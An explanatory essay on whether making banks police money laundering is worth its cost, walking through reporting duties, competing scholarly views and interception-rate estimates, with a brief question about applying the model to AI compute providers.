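# Does making banks police money laundering work for what it costs, and what does the record imply for AI compute providers?

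## How banks are made to look for criminal money

Money laundering means hiding where illegally earned money came from so that its owner can use it openly. A drug dealer will have trouble buying a house with a bag of banknotes. The purchase is much easier if the dealer first passes the cash through the accounts of a car wash, so that it looks like profit. The United Nations estimates that criminals launder $800 billion to $2 trillion worldwide each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?*

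Governments have mostly ordered banks to look for criminal money rather than doing it themselves, and almost every country now requires banks to report suspicious transactions (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025). The resulting laws, private checks, reports and supervision make up the anti-money-laundering (AML) system. It relies on deputization, a legal duty on private firms to check, report or refuse customers on the state's behalf, mostly at their own expense. Critics point to compliance spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the small share of criminal money that the authorities take, while defenders point to how often police use the reports.

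States turned to banks because banks already had each customer's name, address and dated list of payments, which a detective would otherwise have to piece together from witnesses and scraps of paper. Banks also controlled the accounts, so they could turn a customer away or decline a payment. *Anti-Money Laundering*, by the law professor Kathryn Judge and the economist Anil Kashyap, traces the American system to hearings at which Congress learned how organized criminals, inside traders and rich people with secret foreign accounts were escaping the law. In their account, lawmakers first wanted investigators to have the records, and the duty to look for suspicious customers grew out of that.

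### One payment, from the bank counter to the courtroom

A hypothetical American case shows how the parts of the system work together. A cocaine wholesaler owns a car wash through a company in a cousin's name, and the cousin applies for a business bank account.

The bank begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which staff establish who the customer is, who owns or controls it, and what business it does. Banks must verify a new customer's identity and keep their knowledge of the customer up to date, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For many companies, they must also identify the people who ultimately own or control them. Here the cousin's papers are genuine and the car wash exists, so the bank opens the account and notes that it should expect modest cash takings.

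A bank's first reporting duty is to file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never raised it, although GAO calculates that inflation would have taken it to about $72,880 by 2023. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the main US anti-laundering law, the Bank Secrecy Act. Banks and other firms filed 21.5 million CTRs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The cousin knows about the rule and deposits $9,500 on each of five days to avoid a report. Investigators call this structuring, and it is itself a crime.

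Bank software can also catch this pattern. The FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators, publishes the manual that examiners use to inspect banks, and its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes typical filters. One picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another adds up small ones over a couple of weeks. The deposits trip the first filter, and the software raises an alert for staff to review. Meanwhile, the company wires $46,000 to an equipment dealer abroad.

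An alert proves very little, since an inheritance or the sale of a house can set one off. An analyst at the bank pulls the account history, compares it with what the customer said when opening the account, and searches the press. The analyst asks whether a car wash of this size could take in so much cash, and why it would need $46,000 worth of foreign machinery. Finding no innocent answer, the analyst passes the file to the officer or committee at the bank that has the final say.

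A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when transactions total $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also file when such transactions make no sense for that customer and it can find no reasonable explanation. The bank does not have to establish that anyone committed a crime. FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement and calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment." Once its review has found the activity suspicious, the bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Nobody at the bank may tell anyone involved in the transactions about the report, and federal law protects the bank from civil suits over it.

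Filing does not bring back the $46,000, which left the account weeks ago. The account may well stay open, because police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep one running, though the bank decides. So far the bank has done all the work and paid for it. Public employees, paid by taxpayers, do most of the remaining work, but the bank still pays to answer their requests.

The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects these reports and makes them available to investigators. The US unit, FinCEN, trades information with its foreign counterparts through the Egmont Group, an international network of 182 units. FinCEN stores the report in a database that 464 agencies can search. Firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, so one about a car wash can easily go unread until somebody has a reason to look for it.

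A detective already investigating the wholesaler might search for the cousin's name. The detective can then request the bank's supporting documents, which the bank must hand over without a subpoena. The detective can also ask thousands of other institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for the same people. FinCEN reports that agencies made 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025 and got 64,259 positive responses.

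Next, prosecutors ask a judge to freeze what remains in the account, and the bank blocks withdrawals. The wire transfer is harder to recover because authorities in another country have to act quickly. FinCEN runs a program for such emergencies. It is meant for victims of online fraud rather than for drug cases, but its results give some idea of how much money is lost even when people act fast. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the program in fiscal 2025. Its partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million of that went back to the victims.

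Freezing and seizure are temporary. Only confiscation, which US law calls forfeiture, lets the state keep the money permanently. If someone contests it, prosecutors must persuade a court that the money is tied to a crime. In the invented case, they win and confiscate the remaining $1,500.

So a bank can do everything the law requires while the criminal loses almost nothing. A low national total for confiscated money is weak evidence that banks failed to notice the rest of the criminal money. They may have missed it, but it may also have escaped confiscation because nobody searched the database, a detective had no time, a foreign authority was slow, or a case collapsed in court.

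### How the duties grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of accounts and transactions and to report large cash dealings. Banks objected in court to being made instruments of the state, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued over privacy. The Supreme Court upheld the law in split decisions during the 1970s, and those rulings are still part of the legal basis for today's much larger system.

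Money laundering became a federal crime only in 1986, when Congress wanted a way to prosecute people who handled the drug trade's money. The drug trade also led governments to set up the first international body against money laundering, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), after the G7 summit in Paris in July 1989. FATF drew at first on experts from 15 countries, the British finance minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). It sets the international anti-money-laundering standards and rates countries on how well they meet them.

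Banks had fought proposals that would require them to investigate their customers' backgrounds, but Judge and Kashyap observe that those duties passed without meaningful resistance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress also extended compliance programs to many more kinds of business, raised the penalties, and expanded the system to cover the financing of terrorism. FATF widened its mandate to include terrorist financing and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and by 2019 it could claim the commitment of more than two hundred countries. Judge and Kashyap describe the whole history as largely a one-way ratchet. A US reform act that took effect in 2021 was meant to make the reports more useful but left the basic design unchanged.

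The number of SARs is a rough measure of the growth. US firms filed 62,473 in 1996, the year banks began using the form, and 281,373 in 2002, according to the yearly table in FinCEN's *The SAR Activity Review* (2008). Judge and Kashyap give 1.7 million for 2014 and 3.6 million for 2022. Filings reached a record 4.1 million in calendar 2025, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

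That is well below the 4.8 million in FinCEN's annual review, mostly because the two series count reports differently. Jim Richards, who once ran financial-crime risk management at Wells Fargo, told Simons (2025), in *SARs Report for 2024*, that the smaller series counts only original reports. Corrections, amendments and repeat reports about continuing activity add an estimated 20 to 22 percent. The two series also cover slightly different twelve-month periods. Comparing the 3.6 million for 2022 with the 4.8 million for 2025 gives an increase of a third, but the increase on a consistent count was closer to 14 percent.

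Some of the long-run growth in SARs comes from new kinds of filer. Money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money or sell money orders, had to start filing in 2002, and five years later they were filing 46 percent of all SARs. But banks, savings associations and credit unions are also filing more. Together they filed about 2.19 million SARs in 2025, some 35 times as many as in 1996. That could reflect more fraud, better detection software, or banks reporting anything doubtful to protect themselves. Judge and Kashyap find that these explanations are hard to separate with the available data.

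### What the system is supposed to achieve

People who disagree about whether the system works often want it to do different things. In *Anti-money laundering overkill?*, written some years after the 2001 attacks, the economist Peter Reuter gives the main aim of the controls as making it harder to finance terrorism, traffic drugs or loot a poor country's treasury, and treats catching the people who do these things as an associated aim. The controls serve the main aim by deterring or at least obstructing these crimes, and the associated one by providing evidence. The SAR about the car wash serves the associated aim if it helps to convict the wholesaler, even though the $46,000 is gone.

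Seizing money is a third aim, and it can conflict with the other two. If the controls deterred every criminal, there would be nothing to seize. When police ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so they can gather evidence, they may lose money they could have seized.

Governments later used the same system to enforce sanctions. A bank that has to know who owns a company can use the same staff and software to check whether the owner is on a sanctions list. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN examined 7,000 reports from financial institutions and found 454 that described transactions linked to oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets, though Judge and Kashyap stress that the AML system was only one of the tools involved. Sanctioned assets need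 not be the proceeds of crime, so they don't belong in a count of criminal money caught. Terrorist financing raises a similar problem, because the money may be legal until someone spends it on an attack.

A fair test against any of these aims has to separate outputs from outcomes. An output is something the system produces, such as a SAR, an inspection or a fine. An outcome is a change in crime or harm, such as less fraud or fewer drug sales. A conviction is closer to an outcome than a SAR is, but it is still an output, since another dealer may take over the same customers. Outputs are easy to count because somebody has to file them, while outcomes are hard to observe because successful laundering leaves no record and few countries lack such a system, which leaves little to compare with.

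Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, make this complaint about the whole field. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, they argue that FATF and others judge the system by what it produces, such as the number of SARs, which is weak evidence of its effect on crime. US regulators have accepted part of this argument. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules that would judge banks less on whether they followed procedure and more on what their programs achieve. The rules will be difficult to apply because a bank controls the quality of its reports but has very little control over what police do with them.

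Some people who want governments to enforce limits on AI think compute providers could play a similar role to banks. These firms rent out large amounts of computing power for training or running AI models. Like banks, they know who is paying and can cut a customer off, so a legal duty to check and report customers looks like a way to find dangerous projects that officials could not easily find on their own.

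## Four views on whether the system is worth its cost

Whether compute providers should take on a similar duty depends partly on how well it has worked for banks, and people who have studied the banks for decades disagree about that. Critics such as the policy researcher Ronald Pol think the design fails. FATF thinks the design is sound but that most countries carry it out badly. Judge and Kashyap consider the system wasteful but better than no rules. Reuter, writing with the criminologist Michael Levi and the sociologist Terence Halliday, doubts that anyone has the data to say. These positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest, and Reuter has co-written leading statements of two of them.

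### The design fails

In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Pol takes the system's original goal to have been using money flows to detect and prevent serious crime, so the right test would be whether crime fell. But Pol finds that nobody has set a measurable target for reducing crime since the modern system began in 1990, so a substitute measure is needed. Pol had already used one in *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), where the "interim proxy" is the interception rate, here the share of criminal funds that authorities seize or confiscate.

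*The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes figures showing that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1 percent, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

Those numbers alone don't show that the design is at fault, because a good design badly run could also produce them. Pol also argues that governments have kept trying for thirty years to fix what they see as banks' failure to apply the rules properly, and that the results have stayed close to zero throughout. Pol therefore calls blaming the banks "a convenient fiction" and suspects the policy itself.

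Pol admits that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive." Comparing compliance costs with recovered money also leaves out every other benefit. If the bank's report on the car wash helps convict the cocaine wholesaler, Pol's method still counts only the $1,500 that the state confiscated as a benefit.

Pol proposes bringing in specialists in policy evaluation and redesigning the system. Marginal Revolution argues for scrapping the laws, partly because they make banks spy on their customers, an objection that doesn't depend on how many launderers the laws catch.

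Nazzari and Reuter reach a similar conclusion from a much broader review of the research. They find no evidence that laundering is declining or getting harder or more expensive. They say that the rich countries that pushed the system on everyone else failed to adopt important parts of it themselves, that major banks repeatedly broke the rules, and that regulators did too little in response. The United States, for example, does not cover lawyers and real estate professionals, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

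Most of that list describes bad execution, and FATF has many of the same complaints. The case against the design rests on the banks' conflict of interest. Launderers are often profitable customers, as the Global Anticorruption Blog notes in its summary of the review, so a bank may lose money by obeying the law. If that is why banks comply badly, more rules of the same kind may not help much.

Much criminal money also never enters a bank, so even a perfectly diligent bank could not detect it. Drug buyers pay in cash, and dealers use the cash to buy more drugs and cover everyday expenses. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, reports Nazzari and Reuter's conclusion that most drug proceeds may not need laundering through the financial system.

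Their one large concession is that the system helps investigators. American evidence shows that suspicious activity reports often support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers, by adding details or corroborating what police already know. They think the system does some good at catching criminals but fails at preventing crime, which Reuter had earlier called its main aim. They still want a fundamental rethink, because the costs are so high and fall hard on poor countries. Their most striking example, which Bullough retells in *Systemic rot, the launderers at ‘Buckingham Palace’ & zombie trusts*, is South Sudan. FATF put the country on its "grey list" of places with weak controls in 2021, during a humanitarian crisis, and this further limited its access to banking.

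The journalist Oliver Bullough makes the same case for general readers in a 2026 book, *Everybody Loves Our Dollars*. According to El Khoury's (2026) review in the IMF's magazine, *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, Bullough argues that laundering still amounts to roughly 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, as it did in older estimates, and that this isn't for lack of laws or institutions. The range is weak evidence that laundering hasn't fallen, because it could have dropped from 5 percent of GDP to 2.5 percent and still be within the range.

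Bullough also complains that governments deputized private firms instead of giving police and courts enough money and power to do the work, according to the summary of his argument in ACAMS's *Figuring Out Why Money Laundering Wins*. ACAMS is a professional association for anti-money-laundering specialists. On this view, a fair comparison would be between the present system and what more detectives could have achieved with the same money.

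### The design is sound and countries should do more

The organizations that run the system start from some of the same facts. FATF's *Critical measures needed to fight money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) records a joint appeal that the heads of FATF and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime issued with a senior Interpol official in Vienna in May 2025. They reasoned that profit drives organized crime and lets it expand, so taking the profit away weakens it. Almost 80 percent of countries have a low or moderate grade for recovering criminal assets, so they urged governments to recover more and cooperate better across borders.

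FATF had already tightened its standards on asset recovery, and Interpol had launched a new kind of notice that lets police ask other countries about a suspect's assets. Fifty-one countries were taking part in the pilot. "Global defences against illicit finance are only as strong as our weakest link," said FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo. FATF sees the tiny interception rate as a sign that countries have barely tried, whereas Pol thinks it shows the policy has failed.

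FATF's main evidence comes from its mutual evaluations, in which experts from several governments inspect another country and give it two sets of grades. Forty grades cover whether the country has the laws and rules that FATF recommends. Eleven more each cover how well it achieves one goal, such as ensuring that supervisors properly monitor banks and other firms, that those firms check customers and report suspicions, or that officials can find out who really owns a company.

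The effectiveness scale has four grades. "High" means the country achieves the goal to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements. "Substantial" means it achieves the goal to a large extent. "Moderate" means it achieves the goal to some extent but needs major improvements. "Low" means it achieves little or nothing. FATF treats the top two grades as a pass.

FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) pooled the results for 120 countries assessed since 2013. On average, 76 percent of a country's grades for laws and rules were passes, but only 21 percent of its grades for effectiveness were. The pass rate for effectiveness was 43 percent among FATF's own members, which account for about 85 percent of world GDP, and 14 percent among other countries. Only 10 percent of countries passed on supervision and 9 percent on company ownership.

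Countries did even worse on whether private firms do their part. About 97 percent failed, including every FATF member in the sample. But the grade covers lawyers, real estate agents, casinos and others as well as banks. When FATF looked more closely at 59 countries, it found that banks were reporting suspicions in line with the country's risks in 72 percent of them, while real estate agents were doing so in 10 percent.

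FATF argues for continuing because countries respond to pressure. The share of satisfactory grades for laws and rules had risen from 36 percent in 2012. FATF had also publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions for serious weaknesses, and more than 60 of them had since made the changes it demanded. But these improvements were mostly in the law on paper. Nobody can say whether practice also improved, because FATF didn't grade effectiveness until the round that started in 2013.

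Some of the activity seems meant to satisfy inspectors. Countries are supposed to study their own laundering risks and base policy on what they find, and nearly two-thirds of those in the smaller sample finished their latest study within a year of the inspectors' visit. FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and don't focus on results.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) raises a more basic objection to the grades, arguing that FATF labels outputs and activities as "outcomes." For instance, the goal for supervision is that supervisors supervise properly. A country could meet all eleven goals without anyone showing that its crime or laundering had fallen. The Regulatory Review reports that FATF itself has found that strong compliance does not necessarily reduce illegal activity.

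FATF's argument therefore also assumes that a country that ran the system well would have less crime. That may be true, but it is hard to test because hardly any country has run the whole system well by FATF's standards. FATF can therefore respond to each disappointing result by asking countries to try harder. Sharman reports that when Nazzari and Reuter presented their review in the Bahamas in January 2025, FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, replied that the system was a work in progress and that the next round of evaluations would put more weight on effectiveness. FATF's president had promised much the same in the 2022 report.

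### Better than no rules, but wasteful

Judge and Kashyap begin by imagining a United States that never made banks police money laundering. They admit that this is speculative, especially because the law bars investigators from disclosing when and how they use banks' reports. Still, investigators at the agencies that make the most use of the reports told GAO that they relied on them extensively. Without the system, the bank in the car-wash case might never have asked who owned the company, and the detective would have had no database to search. Judge and Kashyap conclude that finding and prosecuting criminals would be more expensive and less effective.

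They make a similar argument about foreign policy, citing the sanctions on Russia's elite and a Justice Department program against corrupt foreign leaders, which had helped to recover and return about $1.7 billion by the end of 2021. Nobody designed the system in 1970 with such uses in mind, and judging it only on drug money would leave them out.

From this they conclude that there is "no doubt" that the system helps deter crime. That goes further than their evidence, which is about catching criminals and enforcing sanctions. By contrast, Nazzari and Reuter, in a passage that Bullough quotes, call the system's failure to reduce either crime or laundering "uncontested." Neither side has the measurements to justify its certainty.

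Having no rules at all is also an easy standard to beat, as Judge and Kashyap recognize. They compare the system with more realistic alternatives too, and find several signs that it falls far short of what it could do. In 2009, for example, the US tax authority offered lower penalties to people who disclosed secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 taxpayers came forward under that program and related ones, and they paid more than $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. The system had failed to expose their accounts for years.

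Judge and Kashyap attribute much of the waste to the fact that banks pay for duties the government imposes. A new duty costs the government very little, so officials have little reason to ask whether it is worthwhile. FinCEN's whole budget for 2022 was under $200 million, while American banks spent more than $45 billion on compliance that year, by one estimate. Judge and Kashyap suspect that another dollar of bank spending achieves far less than a dollar spent on something every investigator could use, such as a good national database of company owners. They would shift money and duties until an extra dollar did about as much good in one place as in another.

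The other source of waste is uneven coverage. Launderers choose channels that are cheap, fast, simple and unlikely to expose them, so money tends to flow to whichever one the authorities watch least. More checks at a well-watched bank then achieve little. The US Treasury said in 2013 that its rules applied to cryptocurrency businesses, but it brought few enforcement actions for years. Terrorists and cybercriminals moved money through the crypto exchange Binance before it agreed to settlements worth more than $4 billion in 2023. The United States has also demanded a lot of information from banks while letting people hide behind companies and trusts, which helped put it first in the Tax Justice Network's 2022 ranking of the world's most secretive financial centers.

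Fixing all this would still leave a conflict that Judge and Kashyap call a trilemma. Governments want a system that works against crime, respects civil liberties and lets everyone use financial services, but at some point more of one means less of another. If the police could read everybody's transactions, they could catch more criminals without shutting anyone out of banking, but nobody would have any financial privacy. Anyone can use cash more or less anonymously, but that also makes it useful to criminals such as drug dealers.

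When checks are expensive, some people lose access to banking. A bank that must investigate a customer wants to earn enough from the account to cover the work, and a poor immigrant who sends small sums home may not bring in that much. The bank may refuse the customer or stop sending money to the immigrant's home country. Banks rarely explain these decisions, which makes them very hard to appeal.

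Comparing costs with seizures misses two advantages of making banks do this work. Each bank makes its own decisions, so someone wrongly turned away by one may still get an account at another. The police also don't get immediate access to every payment. A government agency doing the same work might be cheaper and more consistent, but people would find it harder to get around its mistakes.

Judge and Kashyap think the system could cut a lot of waste before these conflicts become a problem. They propose eight principles for reform and a periodic review of the whole system that would include people who don't work in it. They do not estimate how much money this would save. They doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can help much, because so many of the quantities are nearly impossible to quantify.

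### The data cannot settle it

Levi, Reuter and Halliday made that doubt their main argument in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018). Social scientists ordinarily evaluate a policy by finding out how well it achieves its goals. They found that the official evaluations bore little resemblance to this. Assessors can establish that a country has a financial intelligence unit, a set of laws and a busy inspectorate, and still not know whether criminals find it harder to keep their money.

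They also report that people who drafted FATF's standards were told to ignore costs. The rules were therefore written without considering whether the system was worth its cost, and governments had little reason to collect the figures needed to find out.

A proper evaluation would need an agreed goal, a measure of progress towards it, and some idea of what would have happened without the system. Even the goal is unclear to many of the people doing the work. When ACAMS consulted thousands of its members, one of their most basic requests was for the authorities to state the policy's purpose more precisely. Sharman, describing the consultation, notes that catching launderers and protecting the integrity of the financial system can call for different approaches.

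Measures of progress are hardly better. An earlier review by Levi and Reuter, whose abstract the Transnational Institute reproduces, concluded that the system's effects on laundering methods, laundering prices and people's willingness to commit crimes were known only from anecdotes. It also concluded that the system helped to prosecute some offenders who would otherwise have escaped, but fewer than its advocates had expected.

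The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison with what would happen without the controls, as an invented example shows. Suppose criminals in a country would earn $100 million a year if nobody watched the banks. If the controls deter none of this crime and police seize $1 million, the interception rate, measured by seizures, is 1 percent. If the controls deter half of it and police seize $500,000, the rate is still 1 percent, even though the controls have prevented $50 million in criminal earnings. Someone who sees only the seizures and the remaining crime cannot tell whether the controls deterred any. Somebody at the Bahamas conference raised this objection to Nazzari and Reuter's review, arguing that so sweeping a verdict requires knowing what the world would be like without the controls.

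Critics often say there is "no evidence that laundering is declining," which would be true if laundering were steady or if it were falling and nobody could measure it. According to Coda Story, the Netherlands Court of Audit recently looked at the 13,000 compliance staff at the country's banks and found no evidence that they make a meaningful contribution to preventing and combating money laundering. This is a serious finding about how little anyone knows, but it doesn't establish that the staff achieve nothing.

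While the evidence is inconclusive, the choice of policy depends on which side has to prove its case. Nazzari and Reuter accept that the evidence supports only a tentative verdict, but they still call for a rethink. Their position is consistent if one believes that a government should be able to justify a program this expensive and intrusive, especially after 35 years. Many officials instead want proof of failure before they dismantle anything. Sharman says that when researchers report that the system is "not working," policymakers implicitly answer that it's "not changing."

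Better data may be possible for at least parts of the question. Judge and Kashyap suggest measuring progress separately for domestic crime, foreign corruption, terrorist financing and the integrity of the financial system, so that success at one cannot hide failure at another. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) have tried to estimate the causal effects of AML standards on the legal economy and on illicit activity, in what they describe as the first attempt of its kind. If such estimates hold up, it will be harder to argue that nobody can know whether the system is worth its cost.

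### Where the disagreements lie

Very few of these people defend the system as it stands. FATF complains about box-ticking much as Pol does, and agrees that countries recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. Nazzari and Reuter agree with Judge and Kashyap that banks' reports help investigators, and that there has been remarkably little debate about fundamental reform. A 2025 commentary by the British security think tank RUSI found that private firms were frustrated too, and that a shared "fear of failure" kept them from trying anything new. The disagreements are over narrower questions, and evidence can bear on most of them.

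Pol's case depends heavily on using seizures to measure the policy's success. If the estimates of criminal proceeds are little better than guesses, or if seizures are almost useless as a measure of deterrence, then the 0.1 percent figure is not enough to judge the whole policy. It would still count against FATF's hope of taking the profit out of crime, because that would require seizing much more of the profit.

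The size of the cost matters to everyone except those who think the system is worth any price. The usual totals include some spending that might happen anyway, since banks have their own reasons to identify customers and stop fraud. They also leave out the harm to people such as immigrants who cannot send money home. The true cost could be lower or higher than the usual totals, depending on whether the spending that would happen anyway is larger than the omitted harm.

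The strongest argument for the system is that banks' reports are useful, which even its critics partly accept. They could accept it fully and still object to the number of reports. If investigators would do almost as well with a fraction of the millions that US firms file each year, then Judge and Kashyap are right about both the benefit and the waste.

The positions differ most on deterrence. Judge and Kashyap are certain that the system has some deterrent effect, while Nazzari and Reuter are unable to find one. The answer matters most to FATF's position. A system that helps convict criminals without discouraging others from taking their place might still be worth having, but it would achieve much less than FATF describes.

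How well banks do their checks matters mainly because it helps show whether the system is badly designed or badly carried out. If banks do the checks well and criminals keep their money anyway, the design is probably at fault. If banks do them badly, FATF can fairly say that nobody has properly tested the design, unless the checks are bad because launderers are profitable customers. In that case the design causes the poor performance, and a government that gives another industry the same kind of duty should expect the same problem wherever the customers it worries about also pay well.

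## How much criminal money is seized

Pol judges the system by its interception rate, which is the money authorities take in a year divided by the money criminals make in a year. The best-known estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), is that authorities seize about 0.2 percent of laundered money worldwide. Estimates for the European Union run from about 1 to 4 percent, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance claims 11 percent for illicit crypto.

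Much of that spread comes from what people choose to count. Some count money as seized as soon as police freeze it, while others count it only after a court lets the state keep it. They may then divide that amount by everything criminals earn or only by the part they launder.

### Counting what the authorities take

The amount of criminal money intercepted depends on whether one counts assets frozen or assets recovered, though it should still be easier to measure than the amount criminals earn, since officials know what they have taken. In the year to March 2026, authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland restrained, seized or froze £1.1 billion of suspected criminal assets and recovered £345.3 million, according to the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026). Whatever criminals there earned that year, the interception rate is about three times as high if one uses the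 first figure instead of the second.

The two sums don't cover the same money, either. Some of what the state recovers in one year comes from assets it froze earlier, and some owners get their property back after proving it is legitimate. One large case can also make up most of a year's total. British courts granted restraint orders worth £1.7 billion in the year to March 2022, but a single order accounted for £1 billion of that, according to the Home Office's *Asset recovery statistics* (2025).

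British recoveries have grown by 29 percent after inflation since the year to March 2021. The Home Office statistics don't estimate how much criminals made over the same years, so they don't show whether the share of criminal money recovered also grew.

Court orders can also cover far more than investigators find. In 2025, courts and other authorities granted freezing orders worth €1.13 billion in cases run by the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. That sum is the damage that defendants might have to repay. The office froze €288.93 million in property that investigators located, about a quarter of the total, according to EPPO's *Seizures and confiscation of criminal assets*.

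### The worldwide estimate

Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, calculated the 0.2 percent figure for UNODC. For the numerator, they used data on 62 countries, mostly from the US State Department. They found that 38 of those countries had seized a total of about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering in 2010 or the latest year available. This total is probably too low, because most countries were not in the sample. It may also mix seizures with confiscations, because some of the American data came from the government funds that receive forfeited property.

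For the bottom, they estimated that criminals worldwide made $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 percent of world GDP, and that $1.6 trillion of this was available for laundering through the financial system. Dividing $3.1 billion by $1.6 trillion gives the 0.2 percent. But Pietschmann and Walker also give other totals that could go on the bottom, and the rate changes with each of them even though the seizures stay the same:

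| Bottom of the fraction, 2009 | Amount | Share seized |
|---|---|---|
| All criminal proceeds | $2.1 trillion | 0.15 percent |
| Proceeds available for laundering through the financial system | $1.6 trillion | 0.19 percent |
| The part of that from drug trafficking and other transnational organized crime | $580 billion | 0.53 percent |

Comparing seizures with all criminal proceeds shows how much of their income criminals lose, but the money that goes through the financial system is the better comparison for judging banks. The $580 billion figure makes the authorities look more successful than they are, because it leaves out crimes such as domestic fraud and burglary, while the $3.1 billion probably includes some money from them.

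A worldwide average also hides how few countries seize much criminal money. More than 80 percent of the $3.1 billion came from North America, which leaves at most about $600 million for the rest of the sample. Pietschmann and Walker put criminal income in the United States at roughly $300 billion in 2010, excluding tax evasion. If the United States made nearly all of the North American seizures, it seized a little under 1 percent of its criminal income. Recorded seizures outside North America were about 0.03 percent of criminal income outside the United States. Missing data must explain some of that gap, but probably not all.

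### Why the totals are so uncertain

Estimates of how much money is laundered, which run to trillions of dollars, are much less reliable than the figures for how much is seized, which are in the billions. The most widely quoted range for laundering, 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, goes back to a 1998 speech to FATF by Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Camdessus said that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures and that this range "would probably be a consensus." Pietschmann and Walker point out that the IMF never documented how it reached the range, although the World Bank has traced it to a 1996 IMF working paper.

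FATF extrapolated its own early estimate of the world total from one market, using a few assumptions. It put drug sales in the United States and Europe in the late 1980s at $124 billion and judged that about $85 billion of this, equal to 0.5 percent of world GDP, was available for laundering. It then assumed that drugs made up a quarter of all illegal proceeds and multiplied by four to get 2 percent of world GDP. If it had assumed that drugs made up half, the estimate would have been 1 percent.

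Between 1996 and 2000, FATF tried to find a more scientific basis for the number, with help from the main institutions and experts in the field, but failed for lack of data. Reuter, who worked on the attempt, concluded that the available methods could give no more than "an indicative order of magnitude," but thought this was enough to show that laundering deserved governments' attention.

Pietschmann and Walker got their $2.1 trillion estimate by pooling earlier studies, so it has the same problems as those studies. They note that the results converge once pooled, but that is reassuring only if the studies are independent, and researchers with so little data tend to borrow each other's assumptions.

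Some methods of measuring money laundering have obvious flaws. One flags goods with unusual prices in trade data, since a launderer can move money abroad by overpaying for a shipment. It always flags the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices, so it would treat a tenth of all trade as suspicious even in a year when nobody laundered anything.

Definitions matter at least as much as methods. Reuter estimates that Americans made $224 billion from crime in 2000 excluding tax evasion, and $779 billion including it. Estimates can also change a lot when the same person repeats them. Walker estimated in 1998 that Australian criminals made 1.9 to 3.6 percent of GDP, then lowered the figure to 1.4 to 1.6 percent in 2003, mainly because of a much lower estimate for fraud. If Australian police had seized the same share of GDP in both years, the lower estimate would have almost doubled their interception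 rate.

The true rate may have been several times higher than 0.2 percent, but it is very unlikely to have been anywhere near 20 percent. Pietschmann and Walker estimate that cocaine alone sold for $85 billion in 2009. Even if no other crime had made any money, seizures of $3.1 billion would have been less than 4 percent of the total. To reach 2 percent of the $1.6 trillion, the authorities would have had to seize ten times as much as the researchers counted.

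### Europe's 2 percent

Better figures for the amount seized exist in the European Union, where national asset recovery offices trace criminal property. For *Does crime still pay?* (2016), Europol, the EU's police agency, asked these offices what they had seized, frozen and confiscated from 2010 to 2014. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for seizures and freezes, and 15 for confiscations. Europol compared these figures with an estimate by the research institute Transcrime that illicit markets in the EU generate about €110 billion a year. It concluded that authorities seized or froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1 percent.

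Several countries had no data, so Europol estimated the EU total from those that did. It calculated that seizures averaged €96.3 million a year per responding country, about 0.018 percent of those countries' average GDP. Applying that percentage to the whole EU's GDP gave €2.4 billion a year.

Before averaging, Europol dropped the highest and lowest answers for each year. This is a common way to describe a typical member of a group, but a poor way to estimate a total when one member accounts for most of it. The highest answers ranged from €4.4 billion in 2013 to €9.1 billion in 2010, so in every year a single office reported seizing far more than Europol's estimate for the whole EU. Those answers alone would be 4 to 8 percent of the €110 billion.

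Europol had reason to be careful, because the largest figures that offices reported may be inflated. Offices valued property in different ways, and some counted the criminal's gain while others counted the victim's loss. Europol also described its own figures as conservative. Still, its 2.2 percent is closer to the rate for a typical country than to the rate for the EU as a whole.

Confiscation usually comes three to six years after a seizure, so many of the confiscations from 2010 to 2014 belonged to older cases. In some countries, seized money goes back to victims before the final judgment and never appears in the confiscation figures. For these reasons, the two rates also don't show that half of all seized assets went back to criminals.

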